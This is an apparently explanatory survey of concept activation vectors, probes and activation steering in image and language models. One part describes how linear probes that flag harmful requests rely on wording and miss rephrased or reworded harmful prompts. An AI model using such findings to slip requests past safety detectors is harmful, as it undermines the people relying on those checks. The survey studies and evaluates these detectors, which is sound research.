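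2. Compute the conceptual sensitivity of each copy, then fit a linear model that predicts it from which segments are visible. The model's coefficients, one per segment, form the concept heatmap.
3. Fit another linear model in the same way to the network's output for the class. Its coefficients form the decision heatmap.
4. Calculate the correlation between the two sets of coefficients and multiply it by the sensitivity of the full photograph. The result is the concept dependency score.

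Shukla and colleagues interpret the concept heatmap as showing which regions the network associates with the concept. But the heatmap is built from sensitivities, so it doesn't directly show where the concept is present. With the logit that levels off at t = 2, hiding a zebra's stripes raises the sensitivity from 0 to 3. The striped segments then get negative coefficients, the opposite of what the user would expect. The decision heatmap shows which regions affect the output, but it isn't specific to any concept.

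The reported scores don't settle whether the method works. The table gives the averages over 100 zebra photographs.

| Network | Dependency score, stripes | Dependency score, grassland | TCAV, stripes | TCAV, grassland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| Inception | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.84 | 0.71 |

The paper's text ranks stripes first for GoogLeNet and ResNet and grassland first for Inception, but its table shows the reverse. The paper also tests a smile classifier trained on data in which most smiling people were women. As expected, the average score was highest for smiling women (0.013) and lowest for smiling men (0.004), but the paper gives no measure of uncertainty for such small values.

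### A map of presence and a number for influence

*Visual-TCAV* (De Santis, Campi and colleagues, 2024) separates the two questions. It uses the grid of positions and channels in a convolutional network.

The method starts from a difference-of-means CAV and averages it over positions, which leaves one weight per channel. At each position in a new photograph, it multiplies the channels' activations by these weights, adds up the products and sets negative sums to zero. Scaling the results gives a map M, with values from 0 to 1, that shows where the network detects stripes. The map is the same whether the user asks about "zebra" or "horse".

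For the influence on a class, they apply integrated gradients to the layer's activations, with all activations at zero as the baseline. They keep only the positive contributions and scale them to add up to 1 for the class whose logit rose most from the baseline, and to less for the others. If G<sub>i</sub>(q) is the contribution of channel i at position q, and p<sub>i</sub> is the channel's weight, scaled so that the largest is 1 and with negative weights set to zero, the concept's attribution is

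$$A=\sum_q M(q)\sum_i p_i\,G_i(q)$$

Suppose a zebra's flank has a map value of 1, a contribution of 0.4 in a channel with weight 1, and a contribution of 0.2 in a channel with weight 0.25. The flank adds 0.4 + 0.05 = 0.45 to the attribution. A patch of grass with a large contribution but a map value of 0 adds nothing.

Visual-TCAV therefore estimates how much a concept affects the output, but its map shows only where the concept is present. The values inside the outer sum would show where the influence comes from.

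In one example, a network labelled an ox "Dalmatian", and the method attributed more than half of the normalised Dalmatian logit to the concept "spotted". Other concepts could also account for more than half, since concepts can share channels and positions, and their attributions may add up to more than the total. The method can't show that a concept counts against a class, because it drops negative contributions.

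De Santis and colleagues tested it on photographs of cucumbers, taxis and zebras, with a coloured letter tag for each class. They trained five networks, each with a different share of the pictures tagged, from 0 to 100 per cent, and then tested them on pictures with the wrong tags. The 2018 caption experiment lacked this more direct check. As the share of tagged training pictures rose, accuracy fell, and the attributions of the objects and tags mostly changed as expected. TCAV scores were high for both objects and tags in every network trained with tags, so they didn't show which mattered more.

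The zebra tag was an exception. The network trained only on tagged pictures had learned to label any picture without the other two tags as a zebra, whether or not the zebra tag was there. Visual-TCAV correctly gave the zebra tag an attribution of nearly zero. The tag's map was also empty, since the maps show what the network detects, which may be less than what a person sees. The maps for the other two tags overlapped moderately with their true positions (0.43 and 0.45 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match).

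GPT-5, a language model that accepts images, also judged from 360 explanations whether the object or the tag had mattered more. It was right 98 per cent of the time with Visual-TCAV, 72 per cent with Grad-CAM and 66 per cent with integrated gradients. The comparison favours Visual-TCAV, which gave GPT-5 a separate map and a number for each of the two concepts, so it could pick the larger number. Each heatmap method supplied one picture without numbers.

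A test on ordinary image classifiers is more informative. For each of 49 concept-class pairs, it removed the part of the activations along the concept's direction and measured the change in the class logit. In ResNet50V2, restoring that part raised the logit by an average of 4.23 for the concept with the highest attribution over the whole process, 0.49 for the second and 0.02 for the third. The attributions therefore ranked the directions' effects well, but the test doesn't show whether the directions represent the named concepts.

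### Maps that combine presence and influence

*ConEx* multiplies the two kinds of information at every position, so its heatmaps highlight places where a concept is present and affects the output. The user doesn't have to supply any concepts.

1. A language model suggests visible attributes of each class, such as "yellow beak" for a hornbill, and a segmentation model looks for them in the photographs. The method keeps attributes that occur in at least 15 per cent of the class's pictures and meet a minimum for how well they cover the object.
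2. For each attribute, it computes a difference-of-means CAV from the segments alone, so that the rest of the picture doesn't contribute to the direction.
3. It makes a presence map much as Visual-TCAV does, then multiplies the map by the relevance of the channels at each position. The relevance comes from layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the logit among the units of each earlier layer in turn.
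4. It blanks out the region where the concept is most present and measures the relative drop in the class's probability. If the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the concept's weight is 0.33.
5. It multiplies each concept's map by its weight and adds the maps together.

Blanking out a region removes everything in it. If "striped" and "short hair" both appear on a zebra's flank, hiding the flank gives them nearly the same weight, even if the network relies only on the stripes. The multiplication in step 3 can still separate the two concepts if they use different channels.

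The main tests reveal or delete a photograph's pixels in order of their importance on the map and track the network's output. For a ResNet-50 on bird photographs, *ConEx* scored 59.5 for revealing pixels (higher is better) and 8.2 for deleting them (lower is better). The best of eight heatmap methods scored 58.1 and 9.2. On computer-drawn birds, whose body parts can be removed one at a time, *ConEx* scored 0.78 for covering the important parts and 0.64 for leaving out the others, compared with 0.76 and 0.61 for the best alternatives.

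These results show that the combined map finds important regions slightly better than ordinary heatmaps, but not whether it divides the credit correctly between the beak and the surrounding feathers. In a study with 58 people, participants matched a highlighted concept to the right one of five candidates 72 per cent of the time, compared with 58 and 34 per cent for two other methods that find concepts automatically. This is evidence that the concepts are easy to tell apart, but it doesn't show that the network uses them.

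The researchers did not compare their method directly with Visual-TCAV, because it maps one concept at a time and no single concept should account for a whole prediction. When they used Visual-TCAV's directions in their own procedure, the score for revealing pixels fell from 59.2 to 57.0. They attribute the drop to making CAVs from whole photographs instead of segments. The heatmaps work only for convolutional networks, since a transformer's patches exchange information and may no longer represent their own part of the picture.

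### Stripes on the left, stripes on the right

Visual-TCAV and *ConEx* average the CAV over positions. Without this averaging, a CAV can represent "stripes on the left" instead of stripes in general. Nicolson and colleagues call a CAV spatially dependent if, for every pair of pictures with the concept in two different places,

$$a_{\text{left}}\cdot v>a_{\text{right}}\cdot v$$

They made such CAVs deliberately by placing the striped objects only on the left or only on the right in their synthetic Elements images, and by greying out part of the picture in ordinary photographs. They then reshaped each CAV into the grid and calculated the length of its channel vector at each position. These lengths, the spatial norms, were largest roughly where the concept had been in the examples. Where a spatial norm is close to zero, the gradient at that position has practically no influence on the TCAV score.

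These CAVs can test whether a network ignores position. Suppose a layer has one channel and two positions, and the logit for "striped triangles on the left" has a gradient of 2 at the left position and −0.5 at the right. The left CAV, (1, 0), gives a sensitivity of 2, and the right CAV, (0, 1), gives −0.5. An ordinary CAV with equal entries, (0.71, 0.71), gives about 1.06, which doesn't show the difference between the positions.

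Nicolson and colleagues trained a network on this class. The scores for left-hand stripes and left-hand triangles were high, while those for the right-hand versions often didn't differ significantly from the scores for random CAVs. This was correct, because the network had to use position to do its task. The scores show which side of the frame matters for the class as a whole, but not which part of a particular photograph matters.

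A CAV can also depend on position by accident. If the striped objects in a concept set are all in the middle of the picture, the CAV will mostly represent the middle, and the gradient at the edge of a zebra photograph will hardly count even if the zebra is there. Nicolson and colleagues recommend plotting the spatial norms to check for this. The norms should be uneven for dark corners but even for rulers, which can lie anywhere. When the concept appeared in varied positions across the examples, the average over many CAVs was even, although individual CAVs could still favour some positions.

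### Why the strongest patches matter

A transformer divides a picture into patches and a text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and computes a list of activations for each. The dot products of these lists with a CAV form a map of the concept, but many of the map's values are unreliable. In one example from *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, the maps for "animal" and "person" both highlight a dog reflected in a car mirror, although the photograph contains no person.

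The researchers compared the values for patches that people had labelled as showing a concept with the values for patches from pictures without it. In photographs labelled with surface materials, only about 40 per cent of the labelled patches scored above the 98th percentile of patches from pictures without the concept, even at the best layer. But most pictures with the concept had at least one patch above that threshold. The researchers call the most strongly activated patches or tokens SuperActivators.

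This suggests judging whether a concept is present from the strongest patch instead of the average. Suppose a picture has 256 patches whose values vary randomly around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and one striped patch has a value of 6. That patch raises the picture's average by only 0.02, which is less than the average's random variation of about 0.06. But random variation alone would produce a patch value above 4 in fewer than one picture in a hundred, so the striped patch stands out.

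The table compares four ways of detecting concepts in Llama 3.2 11B Vision, a model that accepts pictures and text. The summary token stands for the whole input. The figures are F1 scores, which penalise both missed concepts and false alarms. A perfect score is 1.

| Data | Average of all tokens | Summary token | Asking the model | Strongest token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO (photographs) | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
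| Pascal (photographs) | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| OpenSurfaces (photographs) | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| PERSUADE (essays) | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.29 | 0.64 |
| El Capitan (text) | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| GoEmotions (text) | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.45 |

Detection was usually best when only the top 5 to 10 per cent of values from labelled tokens passed the threshold. A lower threshold caught more labelled tokens but produced too many false alarms. However, the threshold made little difference for directions from sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to represent each activation with a few features. This is probably because their training already keeps most values near zero.

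The paper explains this by proposing that some parts of a transformer both read a concept's direction and write back along it. In a simplified model of this process, each layer widens the gaps between tokens, and under certain conditions the gaps between the highest values grow fastest. With enough layers, the highest values would even out again, but real models seem to end before that happens.

These tests measure whether a concept is present, not whether it influences an output, and the paper doesn't compute TCAV scores. But an ordinary sensitivity is also a sum over positions, so the same kind of dilution could affect it. This may explain the negative sensitivities for some birds' wings in *Navigating Neural Space*. A user can check by looking at each position's contribution before adding them up. De Santis and colleagues found a related effect in a convolutional network. The overlap with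 one tag fell from 0.43 to 0.25 when they set the range of their maps with plain averages over positions instead of a statistic that gives high values more weight.

The strongest patches can also improve a heatmap. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* averages the activations of the SuperActivators in one input. It then finds which parts of the input make it similar to this average, rather than to the general CAV. On COCO and PERSUADE, these maps matched human labels at least as well as maps made with the general CAV, for all nine heatmap methods tested. In a kitchen photograph, the general CAV's map for "person" also covered jars and pans, while the new map stayed closer to the person. The method works only if the input contains a SuperActivator, and setting the threshold for SuperActivators requires labelled examples.

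## What can concept directions detect in language models?

A language model computes a separate list of activations for each token at every layer. Llama 3.1 8B, a generative model with 32 layers, computes 4,096 numbers per token per layer, so a request of 20 tokens produces 640 lists. The sentences or prompts in a concept set differ in length, so the user has to reduce each text's activations to a list of fixed length and can't flatten them all into one long list the way Kim and colleagues did with photographs.

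To represent a text as a single vector, researchers usually take the activations at the last token, the average over all tokens, or the largest value of each activation across tokens. In a generative model, a token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it. The activations at "kill" are the same in "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?", so only later tokens can reflect the difference. The last token's activations can depend on the whole request, but they also reflect what the model is about to write. In models such as BERT and RoBERTa, which people mostly use to classify texts, every token's activations can depend on the whole text, and the final classification is based on a summary token at the start.

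### Text classifiers

A text classifier has class logits, so the full TCAV procedure applies, as in Wenkmann and Garreau's experiments with film reviews. *Towards Procedural Fairness* (2022) uses TCAV to examine how a toxic-language classifier uses sentiment. This matters because a sad message can be negative without being toxic. *Concept-Based Explanations to Test for False Causal Relationships* (2023) draws new samples of both concept texts and random texts for every CAV, so the spread of the scores also reflects the choice of concept examples, which the usual test does not measure.

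In *Improving Generalizability in Implicitly Abusive Language Detection with Concept Activation Vectors*, Nejadgholi, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2022) asked whether abuse classifiers from before the pandemic would recognise anti-Asian abuse about COVID-19. They called abuse explicit if it contained insults or profanity recognisable without knowing about the pandemic, and implicit otherwise. They defined each concept with 100 tweets and made 1,000 CAVs, each by averaging five tweets' activations at RoBERTa's summary token. They computed scores over 2,000 random tweets instead of abusive ones.

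The table compares the scores with how well the classifiers detected abuse. AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a random abusive text higher than a random harmless one, so random guessing gives 0.5.

| Training data | TCAV score, explicit abuse | TCAV score, implicit abuse | AUC, mostly explicit tweets | AUC, mostly implicit tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets from before the pandemic | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
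| Wikipedia comments from before the pandemic | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Pandemic tweets, mostly explicit | – | 0.35 | – | 0.86 |
| Pandemic tweets, mostly implicit | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.94 |

Nejadgholi and colleagues conclude that the older classifiers miss implicit abuse because they are sensitive only to explicit abuse. The scores correctly indicate that the older classifiers are worse at detecting implicit abuse, but they exaggerate the difference. Despite scores of 0.00, the older classifiers ranked implicit abuse above harmless tweets more often than chance. The classifier in the third row detected implicit abuse well with a score of only 0.35.

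This is probably because they didn't subtract the average of any negative examples when making the CAVs, so every CAV includes a component that all tweets share. Suppose a step along this shared component changes the abuse logit at a rate of −2, and the part specific to implicit abuse adds 1.5. The total is −0.5, so implicit abuse scores 0 even though it raises the logit compared with an ordinary tweet. Their CAVs from random tweets also scored 0.00 instead of the usual 0.5, which fits this explanation. They had tried a linear classifier with random negatives, but the results changed too much with the choice of random texts. Subtracting the average of many random tweets might have solved both problems.

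For one implicit-abuse concept in the last classifier, the average score was 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.42. The standard deviation would be 0.46 if every CAV scored exactly 0 or 1, so most of the CAVs must have scored close to 0 or 1. The average is therefore closer to the share of CAVs that scored near 1 than to a share of tweets, as at the last hidden layer of an image network.

Nejadgholi and colleagues also used the scores to choose new training data. For each candidate tweet, they replaced one of the three tweets used to compute an explicit-abuse CAV with the candidate and computed the average score. A low score suggested that the candidate wasn't explicit. Adding the 3,000 lowest-scoring pandemic tweets to the Wikipedia comments raised the AUC on mostly implicit tweets from 0.64 to 0.81. Adding the 4,000 tweets the classifier was least confident about raised it to only 0.69.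 So the scores helped find gaps in the training data, even if they measured the size of those gaps poorly.

### Harmful requests in generative models

Most recent work on generative models uses the direction as a detector. Researchers collect harmful and harmless requests, record the activations a at one layer, and fit a logistic regression. For a new request, its output is

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot a+b)}}$$

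p estimates how likely the request is to have the label "harmful" in data like the training set, though people often read it as the probability that the model treats the request as harmful. If w · a + b is 2, p is 0.88. But if half the training requests were harmful and only one in a thousand real requests is, a real request with the same score has a less than 1 per cent chance of being harmful. The labels also determine what the classifier predicts. In *Controlling Large Language Models Through Concept Activation Vectors* (2025), the output is meant to be the probability that the generated text will contain a concept such as toxicity, rather than the probability that the request is toxic.

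*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found that such classifiers were more than 98 per cent accurate on unseen requests from their training datasets, but did badly on other datasets. The next table gives the paper's results for classifiers trained on ordinary instructions and one collection of harmful requests. The "new" columns show accuracy on AdvBench, another collection of harmful requests.

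| Model | First layer, same data | First layer, new | Middle layer, same data | Middle layer, new | Last layer, same data | Last layer, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 94.2% | 24.0% | 99.7% | 38.4% | 99.6% | 34.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97.9% | 23.3% | 99.6% | 31.7% | 99.5% | 41.7% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 97.1% | 32.5% | 99.9% | 46.0% | 99.6% | 43.4% |

Accuracy was already high at the first layer, where the model has done little processing. This suggests that wording alone is almost enough to separate these datasets. Simple classifiers that count words and short phrases were also usually over 95 per cent accurate on the same data.

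To test this, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o make harmful requests harmless while keeping their structure, for example by turning "bomb" into "bread". The classifiers still flagged 63 to 92 per cent of these as harmful. When GPT-4o rephrased the harmless versions, the classifiers labelled 83 to 100 per cent of them correctly. The classifiers had learned how the harmful requests in their training data were typically phrased. When asked directly, the models themselves labelled at least 96.5 per cent of the original requests correctly, so they could tell harmful requests from harmless ones even though the classifiers didn't capture the difference well.

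However, the low accuracy on new data overstates the failure. AdvBench contains only harmful requests, so accuracy there is the share that the classifier flags. A classifier could score every harmful request above every harmless one and still flag no harmful requests, if all the scores in the new dataset fell below the threshold. AUC doesn't depend on the threshold, so it distinguishes poor ranking from a badly placed threshold.

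### Matched prompts and new models

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) reports AUC and uses better training data. Its 450 prompts come from XSTest, which pairs types of harmful requests with harmless ones that use the same alarming words, like the two "kill" questions above. Tsatsos averaged the activations over the last eight tokens and tested each probe on types of prompt it hadn't seen. He chose the layer using only the training prompts, which gave layers between 12 and 23 for Llama.

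He then applied the same probes to OR-Bench, a separate set of toxic prompts and harmless ones that sound dangerous. He also applied them, without retraining the probes, to distilled versions of the models, which developers had trained further on a stronger model's written reasoning.

| Model | AUC, XSTest | AUC, XSTest, distilled model | AUC, OR-Bench | Harmless OR-Bench prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
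| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.747 | 29% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.669 | 35% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.702 | 42% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.840 | 29% |

A classifier that used only the text had an AUC of 0.728 on XSTest and 0.640 on OR-Bench. The activations therefore contain information beyond the wording, but for Llama most of the probes' advantage over this classifier disappears on OR-Bench. The probes flagged at most 3 per cent of ordinary instructions, so their false alarms are mainly requests that only sound harmful. The threshold that caught 90 per cent of harmful XSTest prompts caught only 19 to 34 per cent of toxic OR-Bench prompts.

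Distillation hardly changed the probe's AUC, although it rotated the difference-of-means direction between harmful and harmless prompts by 30 to 35 degrees. A probe's score changes only when activations move along its weight vector, so part of this rotation may not affect the score. A TCAV score might still change, because unlike the probe's accuracy, it depends on the logit's gradient, which distillation can also change.

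### Asking the model to classify first

Choosing which token's activations to read can also improve detection. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) add an instruction after the user's request that asks the model to classify the request as malicious or benign. They read the activations at the end of this instruction, then remove the instruction so that it doesn't affect the reply. They tested three models on 13 benchmarks, always leaving the benchmark under test out of the training data.

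The instruction raised the average AUC by 3.8 points for Llama, 3.2 for Gemma and 0.6 for Qwen, whose AUC was already high. Asking the model to choose between the meaningless labels "A" and "B" worked about as well. An irrelevant sentence of similar length didn't help Llama, though it raised Gemma's AUC by 1.3 points. Asking the model to choose seems to matter more than how the choice is worded. The instruction also helped probes that combine information from many tokens.

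This is an easy way to improve detection, but it makes the result harder to interpret as evidence of how the model handles requests, because the activations come from a model that is about to classify the request. The same direction may play a smaller role when the model simply answers.

### Linear probes and recursive feature machines

A recursive feature machine (RFM) is a nonlinear alternative to the linear probe. It trains a nonlinear predictor f of the concept, then looks for the directions in which f changes most across the n examples:

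$$M=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla f(a_i)\,\nabla f(a_i)^{\top}$$

The main directions of this matrix, its top eigenvectors, serve as concept vectors. In the earlier example with striped pictures on both sides of the plain ones, the gradient of f might be (1, 0) on one side and (−1, 0) on the other. These gradients cancel when averaged, but each contributes the same matrix to M, so the RFM finds the horizontal axis that a difference of means misses. Striped pictures lie at both ends of this axis, so a score that increases from left to right would still fail to separate them from the plain ones.

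*Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand, 2026) compared the two methods on sentences from company reports and news. Experts had labelled 2,000 sentences for each of three topics: environmental, social and governance (ESG). The linear probe used one classifier per layer and a logistic regression to combine them. The table gives the accuracy for Llama 3.1 8B, with 95 per cent intervals in the first three rows and the standard deviation between test rounds in the last two.

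| Method | Environmental | Social | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own yes-or-no answer | 0.864 ± 0.029 | 0.822 ± 0.033 | 0.820 ± 0.033 |
| RFM, first vector | 0.894 ± 0.027 | 0.852 ± 0.031 | 0.842 ± 0.031 |
| Linear probe | 0.945 ± 0.010 | 0.921 ± 0.012 | 0.860 ± 0.016 |
| Word and phrase counts | 0.883 ± 0.017 | 0.865 ± 0.024 | 0.856 ± 0.008 |
| RoBERTa trained for the task | 0.957 ± 0.010 | 0.934 ± 0.014 | 0.896 ± 0.011 |

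The first two rows use 500 test sentences, while the others use cross-validation, which tests on different parts of the data in turn. Hazenoot and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with the same 1,000 training and 500 test sentences. The probe beat the first RFM vector in all twelve combinations of four models and three topics, by an average of 4.3 percentage points. Five of these differences were significant after correction for multiple tests. For governance, always answering "no" would be 73 per cent accurate, and word counts did nearly as well as the probe.

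This doesn't show that linear detectors are better than nonlinear ones. The researchers classified sentences using only the RFM's directions, not its nonlinear predictor. They also averaged the similarities over all layers, while the probe learned how much weight to give each layer. Wang and colleagues compared linear and nonlinear classifiers more directly on Gemma. A small neural network and the linear classifiers were all 99 per cent accurate on the original data and 23 to 30 per cent accurate on the harmless versions with the same phrasing. On the rephrased versions, the neural network was 90 per cent accurate and the linear SVM 83 per cent. The more flexible boundary helped a little, but didn't make up for training data in which phrasing predicted the label. Neither study compared its detectors with a difference of means.

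Accuracy also depended on the prompt around each sentence. Across seven wordings of the prompt, accuracy on the governance sentences varied by 7 to 9 points for the RFM methods, 3 to 5 points for a probe on the last token, and at most 2.4 points for a probe on the average over tokens. The average was also best for measuring how much of a text concerns a topic. In artificial paragraphs of ten sentences, its rank correlation with the number of relevant sentences was between 0.82 and 0.93. The strongest tokens, or SuperActivators, are good evidence that a concept is present somewhere in a text, but a single strong token is weak evidence of how often the concept appears.

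### Detection without a sensitivity test

The studies that detect harmful requests and ESG topics don't test whether the direction affects the output, and Tsatsos states that he measured no behaviour and ran no causal test. Their results show that a concept can be read from the activations, not that the model uses it. The method in *Controlling Large Language Models Through Concept Activation Vectors* changes the output by adding the vector to the activations to strengthen a concept or subtracting it to remove one.

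The probe beat the model's own answers by 6.1 points on average, and Hazenoot and colleagues conclude that the activations contain information missing from those answers. But the probe learned from 1,000 expert labels, while the model had only a definition of the topic. Some of the gap may therefore come from the probe learning the experts' conventions for borderline sentences.

Among the text studies, Nejadgholi and colleagues come closest to running both tests, because they report sensitivity and detection for the same classifiers. Wenkmann and Garreau also applied TCAV to a generative model, SmolLM2, but only to study how much the results vary.

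### What would a sensitivity score measure?

A generative model has a logit for every next token, so the user first has to choose which output to test. The simplest case is a question answered with "yes" or "no". If z<sub>yes</sub> and z<sub>no</sub> are the logits of these answers, the sensitivity is the rate at which z<sub>yes</sub> − z<sub>no</sub> changes along the CAV. Using the difference removes any effect that raises both logits equally. This test would have suited the ESG experiment, where the researchers already compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no". Walker's logit influence, which averages such derivatives over examples of the concept, would preserve the size of the effect.

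For a longer reply y to a request x, the log-probability is a sum over its tokens:

$$\log p(y\mid x)=\sum_t \log p(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

y<sub><t</sub> stands for the tokens before y<sub>t</sub>. To test whether a model uses a "harmful" direction when it refuses, the user could write one refusal and one compliant reply, then compute how fast the difference between their log-probabilities changes along the CAV. The TCAV score would be the share of requests for which a small step along the CAV makes the refusal more likely relative to the compliant reply. The result would depend on the wording, since a model can become more likely to refuse while becoming less likely to use the refusal the user wrote.

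A more general version uses replies that the model generates. Let R(y) be 1 if a reply is a refusal and 0 otherwise. If ε is the length of the step along the CAV, the probability of refusal changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{d\epsilon}\,\mathbb{E}[R(y)]=\mathbb{E}\!\left[R(y)\,\frac{d}{d\epsilon}\log p(y\mid x)\right]$$

The user generates many replies, computes how the step would change each refusal's log-probability, and averages the results, counting other replies as zero. This covers refusals in any wording, but it needs many samples before the sign of the average is stable.

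The user also has to decide at which tokens to change the activations. A step at the last token of the request tests something different from a step at every token, and effects at different positions can cancel out. It makes sense to use the same tokens that the detector reads. Saturation is a problem here too. If the model refuses a request almost every time, a small step can hardly change the probability of refusal, even when the direction is essential to refusal. Borderline requests or larger changes to the activations would be more informative.

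## What happens when a language model is pushed along a concept direction?

TCAV calculates what a tiny step along a CAV would do to an output. Steering takes a real step and lets the model continue from there. If a is the list of activations at some layer, the user replaces it with

$$a'=a+\epsilon v$$

and the remaining layers run as usual. Suppose v is a CAV for positive sentiment and the model is continuing the text "The film was". With a positive ε, it should become more likely to write "wonderful", and with a negative one, "dreadful". The conceptual sensitivity is the slope at ε = 0, so it may predict the effect of a long step badly.

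Users normally repeat the step for every token the model generates. Each new token is added to the model's input, so one changed word early on can alter the rest of the reply. If the reply changes as intended, the direction can influence the output, an effect the detection studies didn't test. But the change doesn't show that the model relies on the direction when nobody is steering it.

### Setting the strength for each input

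A step along the concept direction has no effect if its size ε is too small and produces nonsense if ε is too large. The simplest method is to use the same ε for every input. *Controlling Large Language Models Through Concept Activation Vectors* argues that this pushes mild texts too hard and very toxic ones not hard enough. Its method, Generation with Concept Activation Vector (unrelated to Global CAV), sets ε for each input from the concept classifier's output.

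The user chooses a highest acceptable probability p<sub>0</sub>, for example 0.1 for toxicity. If the classifier's probability is already below that, the method does nothing. Otherwise it takes the shortest step along the CAV that brings the probability down to p<sub>0</sub>:

$$\epsilon=\frac{\ln\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}-(w\cdot a+b)}{\lVert w\rVert}$$

Suppose w has length 0.5. If w · a + b is 2 for a request, its toxicity probability is 0.88 and ε is (−2.2 − 2)/0.5 = −8.4. If w · a + b is 0, the probability is 0.5 and ε is −4.4. If w · a + b is −3, the probability is 0.05, so the activations don't change.

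The formula guarantees a certain output from the classifier, not from the language model. If the classifier has learned to detect rude words in the prompt, the step will stop it from detecting them, but the reply may be as toxic as before. The researchers therefore trained two versions of the classifier, one on prompts that ask for toxic or harmless text and the other only on prompts whose replies were actually toxic or harmless.

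They tested both on Llama 2 7B and its chat version, with the 1,000 most toxic prompts from a standard collection. In a second test, the models had to continue 1,000 negative film reviews in a positive tone. Automatic classifiers scored the results.

| Method | Toxicity, chat model | Toxicity, base model | Sentiment success, chat model | Sentiment success, base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.181 | 0.415 | – | – |
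| Prompt | 0.191 | 0.445 | 52.8% | 47.8% |
| Fixed-strength addition | 0.162 | 0.403 | 42.4% | 45.5% |
| Strength per input, trained on prompts | 0.123 | 0.349 | 50.1% | 46.9% |
| Strength per input, trained on replies | 0.088 | 0.396 | 55.7% | 48.3% |

The method roughly halved toxicity in the chat model, a large effect. The sentiment results are much less convincing. The paper claims its method consistently did better than the others, but a prompt beat one of the method's two versions on both models. A method that combines the next-token probabilities of several prompts also scored higher on the base model (49.6 per cent), though its text was much less natural. With 1,000 reviews, differences of a point or two could easily be due to chance.

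It's also unclear how much of the gain over fixed-strength addition comes from adapting the strength, because the fixed-strength method takes its direction from pairs of prompts instead of a trained classifier. Adding the same CAV at a fixed strength would have separated the two effects.

The method can also handle several concepts at once by solving for the smallest total step that satisfies all the classifiers. Increasing the strength for "sports" made replies more about sports, while their formality and sentiment stayed fairly stable. Fixed-strength addition changed formality and sentiment but hardly changed the amount of sport.

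### Is steering better than asking?

The prompts in that experiment made toxicity slightly worse, so they were easy to beat. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) set a harder test, using 500 concepts for each of two layers in two Gemma 2 models, with 144 training examples per concept. For the prompting method, a language model wrote an instruction to include the concept.

To measure steering, they had the models answer ordinary requests, and another language model scored each answer 0, 1 or 2 separately for containing the concept, following the request and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which is zero if any of them is zero. A fluent essay about the Golden Gate Bridge therefore scores zero if the user asked for a recipe. They tried 14 steering strengths for each concept, chose the one that scored best on half of the requests, and reported its score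 on the other half.

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering score (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning a small set of added weights (LoRA) | – | 0.615 |
| Vector trained to detect and steer (ReFT-r1) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Prompting the model worked far better than adding a difference-of-means CAV, and the gap was wider in the larger model. The average score for prompting was 0.71 in the model with 2 billion parameters and 1.07 in the one with 9 billion, while the difference of means scored 0.24 in both.

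Some of these results depend on how well the researchers chose the directions. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) reports that sparse autoencoders can come close to LoRA on the same benchmark if a supervised procedure selects and labels their features. That is a big improvement, but LoRA was well behind prompting in the original results.

*The Geometry Of Conceptors In Neural-Activation Spaces* (Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues, 2026) found a similar ranking in a comparison on five models. It studied conceptors. A conceptor is a filter rather than a vector, and it keeps the parts of an activation that lie along directions in which the concept examples vary a lot and shrinks the rest. The comparison used 596 inputs per model on sentiment, politics, and depression or wellbeing. A language model judged whether each steered reply expressed the intended attitude more strongly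 than the unsteered one.

Adding the difference of means won 13.4 per cent of these comparisons, conceptors won 47 to 50 per cent, and a prompt won 74.4 per cent. Ties counted as failures, so the 13.4 per cent doesn't mean that addition usually made things worse. The conceptors' advantage over addition can't come from using many directions, because a conceptor with only one direction won slightly more often (50.1 per cent) than the full one (47.1 per cent).

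Another variant adapted the strength of the step to each input and won only 11.8 per cent, which is some evidence that adapting the strength isn't enough by itself. But that variant amplified whatever leaning an input already had, whereas the toxicity method pushes hardest on the inputs furthest from the target.

Steering is still useful as an experiment for testing what a particular direction does. A prompt may be the better way to get cheerful replies, but it can't test this.

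### Why a good detector can steer badly

Wu and colleagues found that the linear probe and the difference of means detected concepts equally well, but the probe's steering score was less than half as high. The earlier example with lighting noise suggests why. The best classifier there had the direction (1, −1), but adding stripes moved the activations along (1, 0). Steering along (1, −1) therefore also lowers the second activation, which has nothing to do with stripes.

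Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested the directions between these two extremes. They used the family

$$v_\lambda\propto(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}(\bar a_C-\bar a_N)$$

where Σ describes how the activations vary within each set, and I is the identity matrix. A small λ makes the direction correct strongly for this variation, as a classifier does. As λ grows, the direction approaches the difference of means. In the lighting example, the formula gives (1, −1) at one end and (1, 0) at the other.

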